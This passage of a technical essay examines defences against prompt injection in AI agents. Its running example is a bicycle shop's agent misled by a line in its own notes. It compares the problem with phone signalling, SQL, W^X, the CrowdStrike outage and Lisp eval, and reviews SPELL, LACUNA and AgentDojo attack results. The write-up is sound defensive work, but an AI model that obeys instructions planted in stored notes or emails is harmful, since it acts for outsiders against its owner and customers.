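Under the rule about privileges, the bicycle shop's agent would be unable to write to a file that every session loads while it handles Ms Hale's email, because she may decide how she receives her own invoices but has no authority over the shop's correspondence with other people. The agent could not have added the line about "every reply" while answering a customer. It could not have saved Ms Hale's preference in the shared notes either, so the owner would have to keep a separate record for each customer and have the harness load only the relevant one. A bad note would then affect only one customer's mail. The harness can enforce all of this without understanding the notes, but the agent could no longer use what it learned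 from one customer when dealing with another.

### Telephone signalling

Telephone engineers once removed a whole class of attacks by moving commands to a separate channel. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalls that people in the 1960s could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone. A plastic whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone. This worked because the network sent commands to its switches along the same path as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but callers could always imitate whatever the switches responded to. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, solved the problem by carrying commands separately, so callers' tones no longer affected the switches.

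Schneier sees the same fault in SQL injection and prompt injection, but argues that nobody can yet repair a language model in the same way, because its usefulness depends on data affecting what it does. The essay describes this as models modifying themselves in response to their input. That description conflates training, which changes the model itself, with reading an input such as an email, which adds to the context but leaves the model unchanged. The argument still holds for agents, because a changed context is enough to change their actions.

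A telephone switch carries callers' voices without interpreting what they say, but a company's receptionist has to listen to callers in order to connect them to the right department. A private line for orders from management would usefully prevent callers from posing as the manager. A caller with a good story could still get through to the wrong person, because the receptionist's job is to act on what callers say. An agent that answers email is in the same position. A separate channel could prove which instructions came from the owner, but the agent would still have to read customers' messages and let them influence its replies.

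### What could take the place of the query's grammar

Companies have long followed something like a logic/data policy with their databases. They review changes to the queries in their programs, but let customers change the contents of the tables without approval. Parameterised queries make this safe because they prevent text in a table from altering the structure of a query. The policy fails wherever a query pastes in stored text instead. An agent does the equivalent of pasting every time it loads its notes into its context.

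To do better, an agent would need a structure that is complete before the untrusted text arrives. SQL has a formal grammar, so the database can fix a query's structure before it receives the value. English has no grammar that reliably marks commands (the line about PDFs is phrased as a plain statement), and a model is still interpreting the owner's request when it processes the notes.

The roles in a model's input look a little like placeholders, but the server combines all the messages into one prompt. Even if nobody can forge the markers between messages, nothing forces the model to treat the text between them only as a value.

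Tool definitions are a better candidate. A tool for sending mail could have a field for the recipient, another for the message and a yes-or-no field for attaching an invoice. The harness can reject any request that doesn't fit, so no email could make the agent take an action it has no tool for. However, the model chooses the tool and fills in the fields after reading the email and the notes. In SQL terms, the visitor's text has already influenced which query the program will send. The misleading line in the shop's notes would make the model enter "yes" in the invoice field every time, and the harness would accept each request because it is well formed.

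The fixed field for invoice formats, which the shop's script would read instead of the notes, comes closest to a parameterised query. OWASP notes that input is safe to use in building a query once the program has converted it to something other than free text, such as a date, a number or one of a set of options. The agent might still choose the wrong format for Ms Hale, but its choice could not alter the script or anyone else's invoices. The owner could then reasonably require approval for changes to the script but not for changes to the field, although the agent could record only information that has a field.

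A model can also write a complete plan from the owner's request before the system opens any untrusted text, which restores the order of a parameterised query. This suits a request such as "send everyone on this list their invoice", where the steps are the same whatever the list contains. But if the request is "deal with today's mail", the agent cannot know which steps are needed until it has read the messages, because one customer may want to move a repair to Friday and another may have a complaint about a wheel.

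## W^X: memory that is writable or executable, but not both

A parameterised query stops a database from running a visitor's text as a command. Processors need similar protection because memory holds both programs and their data. Since the early 2000s, operating systems have provided it through a rule called W^X (pronounced "W xor X"), which lets a program write to a given piece of memory or execute code from it, but not both. W^X is in effect a logic/data policy for memory, enforced by the processor. It blocks a very common kind of attack with little overhead, but it has no effect on text that steers a program without being machine code, such as an agent's notes.

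### Programs and data in one memory

Almost all modern computers are stored-program computers, which keep their programs in the same memory as their data. As Anley explains in *The Symbols of Operation*, this makes compilers possible, since a compiler is a program that produces another program. Some early machines relied on this design even for simple tasks. EDSAC, a British computer of the 1940s, had no built-in way to step through a list, so its programs changed the addresses in their own instructions as they ran.

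Nothing in a stored byte marks it as code or data. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an article from Austria's computer emergency response team, explains that memory stores and returns patterns of bits regardless of how the processor will interpret them.

A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites the memory that follows. If the overwritten memory includes the address from which the program will continue, an attacker can supply data that contains instructions and makes the processor run them.

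The first recorded attack of this kind was part of the Morris worm, which spread between Unix computers in 1988. A security review for the US Air Force had described the danger in 1972. Buffer overflows and related memory errors still made up 4,119 of the 40,303 software vulnerabilities that the public CVE list recorded in 2024, by Anley's count.

### How the processor enforces the rule

Operating systems manage memory in pages, which are blocks of typically 4,096 bytes. For each page, the processor consults a table entry containing permission bits. These record whether a program may read the page, write to it or execute code from it. Larkin (2015), in *Kernel W^X Improvements In OpenBSD*, describes W^X as a policy that needs both the operating system, which sets the bits, and the processor, which enforces them. In outline, it works like this:

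1. When a program starts, the operating system puts the program's code in pages that the program can execute but not change. It puts the data in pages that the program can change but not execute.
2. When the program asks for more memory to work in, the operating system supplies writable pages without execute permission.
3. If the processor reaches an instruction in a page without execute permission, it raises an exception instead of running the instruction. The operating system then usually shuts the program down.

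An attacker may still be able to overflow a buffer and redirect the processor to the injected bytes. But the bytes are in a data page, so the program crashes instead of running them. As with a parameterised query, nobody has to recognise the attack, because the processor does not execute anything from that page, whether it is malicious or harmless.

### PaX, OpenBSD and Windows XP

An early version of the rule came from PaX, a set of security modifications to Linux. PaX Team's *announcing PaX* (2000), an October message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, offered a kernel patch and a paper on the theory. Common Intel processors of the time had no permission bit for execution, so a program could execute any memory page it could read. PaX worked around this with what its developers called "tricks", which somewhat reduced speed or usable memory.

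The developers also dealt with an obvious loophole. A program could write code to a page while the page was writable, and then ask the operating system to make it executable instead. The page would never have both permissions at once, but the new code would still run. The PaX Team therefore considers four properties of each region of memory: whether it is writable now ($W$), whether it is executable now ($X$), and whether the program could later make it writable ($W'$) or executable ($X'$). In this notation, new code can get in whenever

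$$(W \lor W') \land (X \lor X')$$

A check of current permissions alone would test only $W \land X$. PaX tries to keep the longer condition false for as long as the region exists, so a page that starts out writable can never become executable, except in some older code libraries that the system has to adjust as it loads them. An attacker can still write a file to disk and then have the program load it as code. The developers left preventing this to other software that controls access to files.

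OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, introduced W^X under that name in version 3.3. *OpenBSD 3.3 released* (Miller, 2003) announced it for four processor families that had a separate execute permission, but not yet for i386, the family used in most personal computers. Six months later, OpenBSD added "best effort" protection for i386 by rearranging programs so that their code and data were in separate areas of memory (OpenBSD, 2003).

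OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt (2003), wrote in *Buffer overflow prevention* that writable pages were not executable by default, until a process asked for memory with both permissions. This was looser than PaX's restrictions. OpenBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, took much longer to comply. In 2014, Larkin found that parts of it still held data in memory that was both writable and executable. The repair was supposed to take a month but took most of a year.

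Microsoft brought the idea to many more users in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, under the name Data Execution Prevention. Microsoft's *Just follow the rules and nobody gets hurt* (2003) had warned programmers about the change. Some had generated code without requesting permission to execute it, and the code ran anyway because i386 processors could execute any memory they could read. New processors from AMD and Intel treated reading and executing as separate permissions.

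Andersen and Abella (2004) explain in *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the service pack that the protection covered only Windows' own system programs by default. A user could extend it to every program except those on an exemption list, and an administrator could apply it to all programs without exception. The narrow default was meant to keep older software working. The PaX Team wrote on its website that Microsoft had adopted the idea "four years late".

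### What W^X leaves open

The PaX Team lists three things an attacker might do after gaining control of a program's memory:

- introduce new code and run it
- run the program's existing code in the wrong order
- run the existing code in its normal order, but on data of the attacker's choosing

W^X prevents only the introduction of new code, so attackers turned to reusing code already in memory. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that short sequences of a program's own instructions could be combined to perform any computation. Engineers have since developed defences that restrict the order in which a program's instructions can run, though Anley writes that nobody has found a universally effective one.

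W^X is still useful. A system that blocks new code and also restricts the reuse of old code leaves an attacker with much less to work with than a system that does either alone. The PaX Team had already answered the argument that W^X is pointless, saying that each defence looks useless only if one assumes the other is missing.

Some programs cannot obey W^X in its strict form. A just-in-time compiler, which almost all modern web browsers contain, writes machine code while a program is running, usually to make the program faster, and then executes that code. PaX lets an administrator exempt such programs, but the PaX Team states that it can then make no guarantees about which attacks will fail against them. On Windows, a just-in-time compiler had to request executable memory explicitly. Andersen and Abella recommended that it give up write access once the code was finished, which shortens the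 time in which an attacker could tamper with the code. But the program itself requests the change of permission, so this offers little protection if an attacker already controls the program.

### Code that the processor never sees

The last item on the PaX list, existing code running in its normal order on data that an attacker has chosen, matters most for agents. Every interpreter works by running its existing code on data. When someone runs a Python script, the processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data. A script in non-executable memory can delete files without violating W^X, because the interpreter contains approved code for deleting files and runs it when the script calls for it.

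Anley raises the same difficulty with the question "is a shell command code?" A C program can pass a line of text to a standard function called `system()`, which gives it to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The processor treats the line like any other string of characters. Anley suggests that people who want to control a program's behaviour should probably define code as data that controls that behaviour. Anley's list of what this might include starts with directly executable code and goes on to shell commands, addresses that determine which instruction runs next, positions in arrays, and even numbers that give the size of a piece of data. Little data falls outside this definition, so an approval gate that used it would hold nearly everything.

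Office documents are a more encouraging precedent. Microsoft let them contain macros, small programs that run inside Word or Excel, and for years attackers used macros to spread malware through files that users thought were passive. According to CERT.at, the remedies include disabling macros by default and using a separate format, .docx, that is not allowed to contain them. This rule based on file type works because the program that opens the file enforces it. Every's `isCodeFile` function also sorts by file type, but no program enforces the result when an agent later reads a Markdown file.

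Like a script, a language model's context is data to the program that processes it. The processors that run the model execute a fixed program for multiplying and adding numbers, and the model's parameters and the tokens in its context are that program's data. The processors carry out the same kinds of operations whether the shop's agent reads a poem or the line about sending a PDF "with every reply". The server could enforce W^X perfectly and the agent would still attach the invoices, because a prompt injection can succeed without breaking any rule about memory.

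On older Intel processors, permission to read a page was also permission to execute it. Language models have a similar problem, because nobody can guarantee that a model will read a file without following instructions in it. Engineers solved the hardware problem by adding a bit to each page table entry, which the processor checks when it fetches an instruction. A language model has no separate step at which it starts following instructions, so there is no equivalent place for the check.

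### The CrowdStrike outage

A release policy at the US security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen when people classify an interpreter's input as data and therefore check it less carefully. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a memory error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. "Sensor Content" includes the sensor's code. "Rapid Response Content" consists of rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, which the sensor downloads in "channel files" and reads with a component called the Content Interpreter. Before the outage, the two followed different routes to customers:

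| | Sensor Content | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Extensive automated and manual tests | An automatic validator, plus a stress test when a new type of rule was introduced |
| Release | First inside CrowdStrike, then to early adopters, then to everyone | To customers' machines without these stages |
| Customer's control | The latest version or either of the two before it | No comparable choice of versions |

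CrowdStrike had good reason to take the quicker route, because attackers change their methods often and it wanted its sensors to recognise a new method without waiting for a new version of the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a February 2024 version of the sensor. That version introduced a new type of rule for detecting misuse of certain channels that Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect at first because the rules used in tests and in the first releases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing value.

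On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, one of which specified something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. The validator passed that rule because it had also been written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the Content Interpreter tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It did not check whether the position was inside the list, so it read past the end and got a number that did not point to valid memory. The sensor tried to use that number as an address, and Windows crashed.

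CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already received it could crash again on restarting, and many needed repair by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later.

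CrowdStrike insists in its analysis that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". This is correct in the sense that matters for W^X, because the processor never executed the channel file, and the crash came from trying to read invalid memory. But the file determined which value the sensor's code would read, and that code ran in a part of the system where a bad read stops the computer. The label, though accurate, was therefore a poor guide to how carefully CrowdStrike should release the file.

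The case does not show that the full process for sensor releases would have been enough on its own, since the mismatched code had passed through it in February. Microsoft's certification programme had a similar limit. CrowdStrike submitted each sensor version for testing with the channel files that existed at the time, so the certificate could not cover what the interpreter would do with a file written in July. A reviewer who approves an interpreter is approving a program whose later behaviour depends on input the reviewer has not seen. An owner who approves an agent's code and then lets its notes change freely is in much the same situation.

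Most of the changes that CrowdStrike made afterwards concerned the content and the way the sensor reads it:

- The build process now checks that the number of fields in a definition matches the number the code supplies.
- The interpreter checks that a requested value exists before reading it.
- Automated tests use something other than a wildcard in every field.
- CrowdStrike tests each new rule, and does not rely on the test it ran when it introduced that type of rule.
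- New rules go to a small group of machines first, and then to successively larger groups if nothing goes wrong.
- Customers can choose where and when to install content updates.

CrowdStrike still calls the content data, but now releases it more like code. The staged release would probably have helped most in July, because machines crashed soon after loading the file, and the crashes would have been hard to miss in a small group.

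Microsoft has since required security companies in its partner programme to roll out releases gradually. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), it also announced a preview of a way for security products to run outside the kernel. Running outside the kernel limits the damage an interpreter can do when its input is bad, as NanoClaw's container does for an agent.

CrowdStrike's interpreter was much easier to fix than a language model would be. Its rules are patterns matched against a fixed set of fields, so an engineer can list the ways a rule might refer to a missing field and block each one. There is no such list of the ways a note in the bicycle shop might mislead an agent. CrowdStrike's failure was also easy to notice because computers crashed, whereas an agent misled by a note keeps running.

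### A W^X rule for agents

In the simplest equivalent for agents, the harness would never use text that the agent can write as guidance. Some products already apply this rule to particular files by making them read-only, as NanoClaw does with its composed `CLAUDE.md`.

Like PaX, the rule would have to consider later permissions as well as present ones. The shop's agent writes to `customer-notes.md` on Monday, and the harness loads the file on Thursday. The agent never writes the file while the file is guiding a session, so a rule against doing both at once would not prevent the failure. The harness would have to stop text from ever moving from the writable class to the guidance class, including when the agent copies it to another file. PaX left the equivalent route, in which a program writes a file and later loads it as code, for other software to block.

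In the bicycle shop, the harness would stop loading the notes at the start of each session, so the line about "every reply" would no longer affect every message the agent sends. That would be an improvement, and it would also have helped against the published attack on ChatGPT's Memories feature, which relied on stored text entering later conversations. But the agent could still open the notes itself, for instance to check Ms Hale's address, and the line could then act as an instruction, because a model can follow any text it reads, just as an old Intel processor could execute any memory it was allowed to read.

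A stricter rule could forbid the agent to read anything it had written. The line could then never return, but the agent couldn't read the rest of its notes either, so it would have no memory. The rule also wouldn't cover email from customers, because the agent doesn't write it. W^X protects a program from injected code no matter who supplied the bytes. An equally broad rule for an agent would stop it from reading any text an outsider can write, and an agent that answers email can't work under that rule.

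Enforcing the rule restricts ordinary programs almost not at all, because they seldom need to execute what they write. When Larkin had finished separating writable from executable memory in OpenBSD's kernel on 64-bit PCs, a search found no kernel code that depended on having both. The rule would restrict an agent that is meant to learn more, because such an agent acts every day on what it wrote earlier. Ms Hale gets her invoices as PDFs only because a later session acts on what an earlier one wrote.

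An agent with a memory is thus more like a just-in-time compiler than an ordinary program. Its owner could exempt its notes from the rule, as administrators exempt such compilers from PaX, but would lose the guarantee in the same way. The exemption would at least be explicit, and an owner who has listed `customer-notes.md` as a file that can change the agent's behaviour is less likely to assume that edits to it are harmless.

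The owner could also decide which notes become guidance. The agent would write to a draft file that the harness does not load in later sessions. From time to time, the owner would read the drafts and move the useful lines to a file that the harness loads and the agent cannot change. Unlike a just-in-time compiler, which requests its own change of permission, the agent could not make this change without the owner. This moves the approval gate from writing to loading, so the agent can take notes without interrupting anyone and the owner can review related notes together. The drawback is a delay, since Ms Hale might order another tyre before the owner has read the note about her invoices.

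The owner would still have to guess the effect of the line about "every reply" from its wording. As CrowdStrike's staged releases suggest, the harness could also try the drafts before the owner adopts them. It could run the agent on copies of last week's mail, with and without the new lines, and show the owner how the replies differ. If someone had asked about opening hours that week, the owner would see an invoice attached to the answer. Otherwise, the trial might reveal nothing unusual, much as CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases revealed nothing because all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field.

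## Lisp and other languages in which code is ordinary data

W^X is a minor restriction because most programs never need to execute what they write. But programs in Lisp, a family of languages dating from around 1960, often build other programs and run them. A Lisp program has the same form as the lists it processes, so nobody can tell from the form whether a list is code. Lisp programmers can still keep untrusted text from running, because a list does nothing until a program passes it to an evaluator, and the programmer chooses where that happens.

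### A program written as a list

John McCarthy published the first paper on Lisp in 1960. A Lisp program consists of nested lists in parentheses, and lists are also the language's main data structure. The expression `(+ 1 2)`, which adds two numbers, is a list containing a plus sign, a 1 and a 2. Programmers call languages with this property homoiconic, from the Greek for "same" and "representation".

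The word "homoiconic" comes from work on TRAC, a text-handling language that Calvin Mooers designed in the early 1960s. Mooers and L. Peter Deutsch introduced the word in a 1965 paper, quoted in Expressions of Change's *Don't say “Homoiconic”* (2018). They called TRAC homoiconic because its procedures looked the same to the user as they did inside the machine. Lisp, now the standard example, did not qualify at the time because people mostly wrote it in one notation while the processor worked on another. Kay's doctoral thesis, *The Reactive Engine* (1969), applied the word to both TRAC and an interactive version of Lisp.

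Programmers still disagree about what homoiconicity means. *Bicameral, Not Homoiconic*, an essay from Parenthetically Speaking by a long-time Lisp developer, points out that any language with text strings can hold a program as data. Python isn't usually considered homoiconic, but a Python program can store the text `hello = 1`, cut it up and put it back together. To run a stored program, a language needs a way to execute it, usually a function called `eval`, which Python and JavaScript have as well as Lisp.

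### Quote and eval

The example below uses Clojure, a modern Lisp. Each line shows an expression and its result:

```
(+ 1 2)                           3
'(+ 1 2)                          (+ 1 2)
(first '(+ 1 2))                  +
(eval '(+ 1 2))                   3
(eval (cons '* (rest '(+ 1 2))))  2
```

In the first line, Clojure evaluates the list and gets 3. The apostrophe in the second line is the quote operator, which makes Clojure return the list without evaluating it. The program can then handle it like any other list, for instance by taking its first item. The fourth line passes the quoted list to `eval`, which adds the numbers. In the last line, the program replaces the plus sign with a multiplication sign and evaluates the new list, so it has written and run new code.

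The same three items are data in the second line and code in the fourth. A program for the bicycle shop could store the list `(send-invoice "Hale")` for years, print it, or count its items without sending anything. It would send the invoice only if it passed the list to `eval`. The quote operator works whatever the list contains, because evaluating a quoted expression returns its contents unchanged.

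A reviewer can therefore search a program's source for calls to `eval` and the few related functions that load code. If there are none, text the program reads cannot run as Lisp. If there are any, the reviewer must work out which text could reach them, which may be difficult. Parenthetically Speaking advises against most uses of `eval` because the code it runs is not visible in the source, which makes security checks much harder and some kinds of analysis impossible.

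### Readers that do not evaluate

Before a Lisp program can use text from a file, a component called the reader turns the characters into lists. The reader checks that the parentheses match and nest properly, but not whether the result makes sense as a program. Parenthetically Speaking gives the example `(lambda 1)`, which the reader accepts although most Lisps would reject it as a program.

Reading should therefore be harmless, but some Lisps have a notation that makes the reader evaluate an expression while reading it. Clojure's ordinary reader acts on this notation by default, so a program meant only to load a settings file could run code that a stranger had put in it.

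Clojure programmers can turn the notation off with a switch, `*read-eval*`, or use a separate reader for EDN, a data format based on Clojure's syntax. The EDN reader cannot evaluate code, so its safety does not depend on a switch that another part of the program might change. A programmer can attach functions to labels in EDN, for example to turn a labelled string into a date, but the labels in a file can only call functions that the programmer has supplied.

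### From evaluating JSON to parsing it

Web developers made a similar change. JSON, the format in which most web services exchange data, is based on JavaScript's notation for objects and lists. In the early 2000s, a web page could therefore pass a server's reply to JavaScript's `eval` and get back the data it described. But if the reply contained a function call, the browser would run the call too, with all the page's privileges. In *LACUNA*, a paper on agents that write their own code, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that JavaScript's `eval` runs a string in the current scope without checking it in advance.

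Some early libraries searched the text for anything that was not valid JSON before calling `eval`. This worked only if the search patterns were correct. The 2009 edition of the JavaScript standard added `JSON.parse`, which builds the data without evaluating the text.

JSON has objects, lists, strings, numbers, true, false and null, but no way to write a function call. If a string contains JavaScript code, the parser returns the string. An engineer can go through the grammar rule by rule and confirm that each rule only builds a value. As with a parameterised query, the guarantee holds whatever the text contains, as long as the parser itself has no bugs. The components that can read a text differ in what the text can make them do:

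| What reads the text | What the text can cause |
|---|---|
| `eval`, in Lisp or JavaScript | Anything the surrounding program can do |
| Clojure's ordinary reader | Running code, unless `*read-eval*` is off |
| The EDN reader or `JSON.parse` | A data value or an error message |
| A language model with a harness | Any tool call the harness allows |

A logic/data policy can therefore work well for a Clojure program. A reviewer approves the source and confirms that the program reads its settings files only with the EDN reader. The owner can then let people edit the settings without approval, and no edit can introduce new code. An edit can still introduce a value that the program handles badly, as happened with CrowdStrike's channel file.

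The guarantee also covers only the parser. Storing the bicycle shop's notes as JSON would help no more than storing them in a database, because the model would still read them.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

Language models resemble Lisp in that their output is the same kind of material as their input. A model's output is text, and any text can be part of a later prompt, so an agent can write instructions for another agent or for its own next session. Language models resemble TRAC even more closely. *TRAC, a procedure-describing language for the reactive typewriter* describes a language that can treat any string, at any time, as a procedure to run, a name or text.

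*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents. It presents JAZ, a framework in which a program calls a model through a function named `invoke`. The function accepts any named inputs and does not distinguish between prompts, tools and ordinary data. Everything given to the model, including the prompt and the session history, is also a variable that the model's code can use.

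Li and colleagues had a JAZ agent work through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and revise its own prompt and tools after feedback on each task. It scored 74%, while ACE, a harness designed specifically for self-improvement, scored 70%. An approval gate that treated prompts as logic would have had to hold those revisions for review.

Language model agents have no reliable equivalent of Lisp's quote operator. Lisp evaluates a list only where the program calls for it, and a quoted list stays quoted whatever it contains. Quotation marks around a customer's email give no such guarantee, and researchers have measured how often models follow text they were told to treat as data. A Lisp program can also count the items in a list with code that can't evaluate the list. An agent uses the same model to count how many customers want PDFs and to decide whether to attach one, so any step that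 reads the emails might also follow instructions in them.

Language models are also less dependable than `eval` when someone does want the text to take effect. `(eval '(+ 1 2))` returns 3 every time, whereas an agent may follow a note in one session and overlook it in the next. A Lisp programmer can learn what a list does by running it in a sandbox, but a trial run of the shop's notes gives weaker evidence, because the next session may go differently even with the same mail.

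Agents can still benefit from Lisp's approach if the model writes programs and a conventional evaluator or compiler runs them. Two designs from 2026, SPELL and LACUNA, do this.

### SPELL

SPELL is a small Lisp embedded in Clojure. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, designed it for agents that control their own loop. In an ordinary agent, the harness decides what goes into the model's next prompt. In SPELL, the model writes a program that decides this, and the harness only runs the program. O'Connor defines the basic step as

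$$\text{self-call}(\textit{prefix}) := \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\textit{prefix}))$$

The model receives the beginning of a program and completes it, and the system evaluates the whole program. The program can then call the model again with a new beginning, usually an extended copy of its own text.

If the first version of the program sent an email, the copied line in the second version might send it again. SPELL prevents this with `quote` and `eval`. Functions with outside effects, such as reading files or calling the model, aren't available in the main body of a program. The body can only describe such an action as a quoted list. When the body finishes, an outer `eval` receives its last expression, and the functions are available only there.

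For the bicycle shop, with made-up functions for mail, a program might look like this after two turns:

```
(quine completion (eval (do
  (quine prompt "Answer Ms Hale's email.")
  '(!call-now message (mail/read 12))
  (def message "Could I have my invoice as a PDF?")
  '(!call-now sent (mail/send "Your invoice is attached.")))))
```

The outer `quine` gives the program access to its own source. The program works as follows:

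1. On the first turn, the model writes the third line. It is the last expression, so `eval` carries it out and reads the message.
2. SPELL adds the message to the program as a string, in the fourth line, and calls the model again with the longer text.
3. The model writes the fifth line, and SPELL evaluates the program from the top.
4. The request to read the message is no longer the last expression, so it is now just a list. Only the request to send the reply takes effect.

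O'Connor presents this as a way to avoid repeating actions, not as a defence against prompt injection. It does give the evaluator some protection, because Ms Hale's message is a string. Even if she had written valid SPELL code in it, the evaluator would return the text without running it. But the model has to read the message to write the fifth line, and no quote operator prevents it from treating the text as instructions.

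SPELL also gives the model more freedom than an ordinary harness does. O'Connor proves that when a system prompts a model and evaluates its reply, the model can choose any possible next state of the system, because every such state is itself a program that the model can write as its reply. A developer who wanted an approval gate would therefore do best to build it into the functions that have effects. The person who sets up a SPELL agent already chooses which groups of these functions it gets, and can, for instance, let it read files but not write them.

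O'Connor tested SPELL on existing models, none of which had any training in the language. The main comparison was with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4 in both:

| Benchmark and reasoning effort | SPELL | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.1 (command-line tasks), high | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs), medium | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 |
| SWE-bench Lite, high | 171 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
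| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents), medium | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| AppWorld, medium | 42.1% | 63.2% |

On Terminal-Bench at high effort, Codex cost about twice as much as SPELL. SPELL agents used far fewer tokens, partly because they removed old tool results from their own context. The models mostly wrote simple programs that imitated an ordinary agent loop, but they could do more when asked. In games that required an agent to coordinate other agents running at the same time, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. These results show that models can work inside a strict evaluator with a moderate loss of accuracy on coding tasks and a larger loss elsewhere. None of the benchmarks measures resistance to injected instructions.

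### LACUNA

LACUNA adds a compiler's checks to code that an agent writes while it is running. Zhao and colleagues built it in Scala 3, a language in which every value has a type, such as a whole number or a list of strings. A programmer leaves a gap in the program for the model to fill by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `task` describes the job in words and `T` is the type of result that the program needs. When the program reaches the gap:

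1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the required type, the surrounding code, and the names and types of the variables available at that point.
2. The model writes Scala code to produce the result.
3. The compiler checks the code as if a programmer had written it there.
4. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise, LACUNA returns the error messages to the model, which can try again up to a set limit.

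LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, the model is supposed to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but it writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. Python's or JavaScript's `eval` would carry out the subtraction before anything went wrong. LACUNA's compiler rejects the code because a sentence isn't a number, so none of the code runs and the balance is still 100.

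Capture checking, an optional feature of Scala, also limits what the code can reach. Access to a file or the network is a value that the programmer passes to a particular part of the program, and code without that value cannot use the resource. The compiler enforces this even if an attacker completely controls what the model writes. The guarantee requires a "safe mode" that stops code from bypassing the type system by looking up program parts by name at runtime or launching other programs.

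#### Skills as functions

An agent's skills are usually written guidance, and nothing forces the model to follow every step. In LACUNA, a skill is a function with fixed types for its input and result. Zhao and colleagues sketch three versions of a skill for reviewing code changes. The first passes the entire job to the model. The second uses ordinary code to pick out the risky files and asks the model for a note on each. The third is entirely ordinary code. In the second version, the model cannot skip a risky file because ordinary code controls the loop over those files.

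The bicycle shop could have a function that takes an email and returns a reply containing text and a yes-or-no value for whether to attach an invoice. The compiler would stop the model from returning anything else or using a tool the shop had not provided. But it would accept a mistaken "yes", as would a harness checking a tool request. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code with the right types can still do the wrong thing.

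The types do not separate instructions from notes either. LACUNA's `task` is a string, and so is each saved note in the paper's example of a memory tool. A programmer could give them different types so that the compiler keeps them apart in the program, but a model that needed both would still receive both as text.

An agent can also revise its skills during a long session by defining a new function with the same name and types as an old one. Later calls will use the new version. If the shop's agent rewrote its reply function to attach an invoice every time, the compiler would accept the change because the types match. A type checker can replace a human reviewer for some questions, such as whether the new function can reach the network, but it can't check whether the owner wants the new behaviour.

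#### Experiments

Zhao and colleagues first tested the compiler on its own with about 400 combinations of surrounding code and inserted code, some valid and some faulty, and it handled all of them correctly. They then gave agents research questions from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the pieces of code, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly.

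They also ran 392 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated customer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper describes these results as "on par", but the 14-point gap is substantial. In the retail tasks, which are closest to the bicycle shop's work, the gap was 22 points. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. In one of the four domains, the compiler rejected 89% of that model's code. Rejected code never runs, so the safety guarantee held throughout, but an agent completes few tasks if its code keeps being rejected.

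The prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's requests in the results of an agent's tools. Each agent had access only to what its task required. Seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 949 succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini. The comparison also included two other defences. CaMeL runs the model's plan in a restricted interpreter, and TACIT is an earlier system from the same research group. Each allowed no successful attacks with Gemini and one with o4-mini. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so the figures don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without a defence.

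Capture checking cannot prevent an attack that uses only the access a task needs. The compiler can stop the bicycle shop's agent from opening the accounts or contacting another server, but not from sending a customer the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues link the few successful attacks to this limit.

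## Tests of whether language models separate instructions from data

LACUNA's compiler limits what an agent's code can do, but the model that writes the code may still follow a command in a customer's email. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often models follow commands in text they should only process, and have tried to lower that rate with prompts, training and changes to the models themselves. The best models now ignore almost every injected command in published tests. But these results are averages, and most of the injected commands in these tests are obviously out of place, unlike the line in the bicycle shop's notes.

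### The separation score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition that applies to any model, however its developers built it. They treat a model as a function $g(s, d)$ with two inputs, a task $s$ and some data $d$. They then take a probe $x$, a short command unrelated to the task, and place it once with the task and once with the data. The separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs in the two cases:

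$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\; D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far two probability distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, data and probes. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would score zero, because the string would be the same both times.

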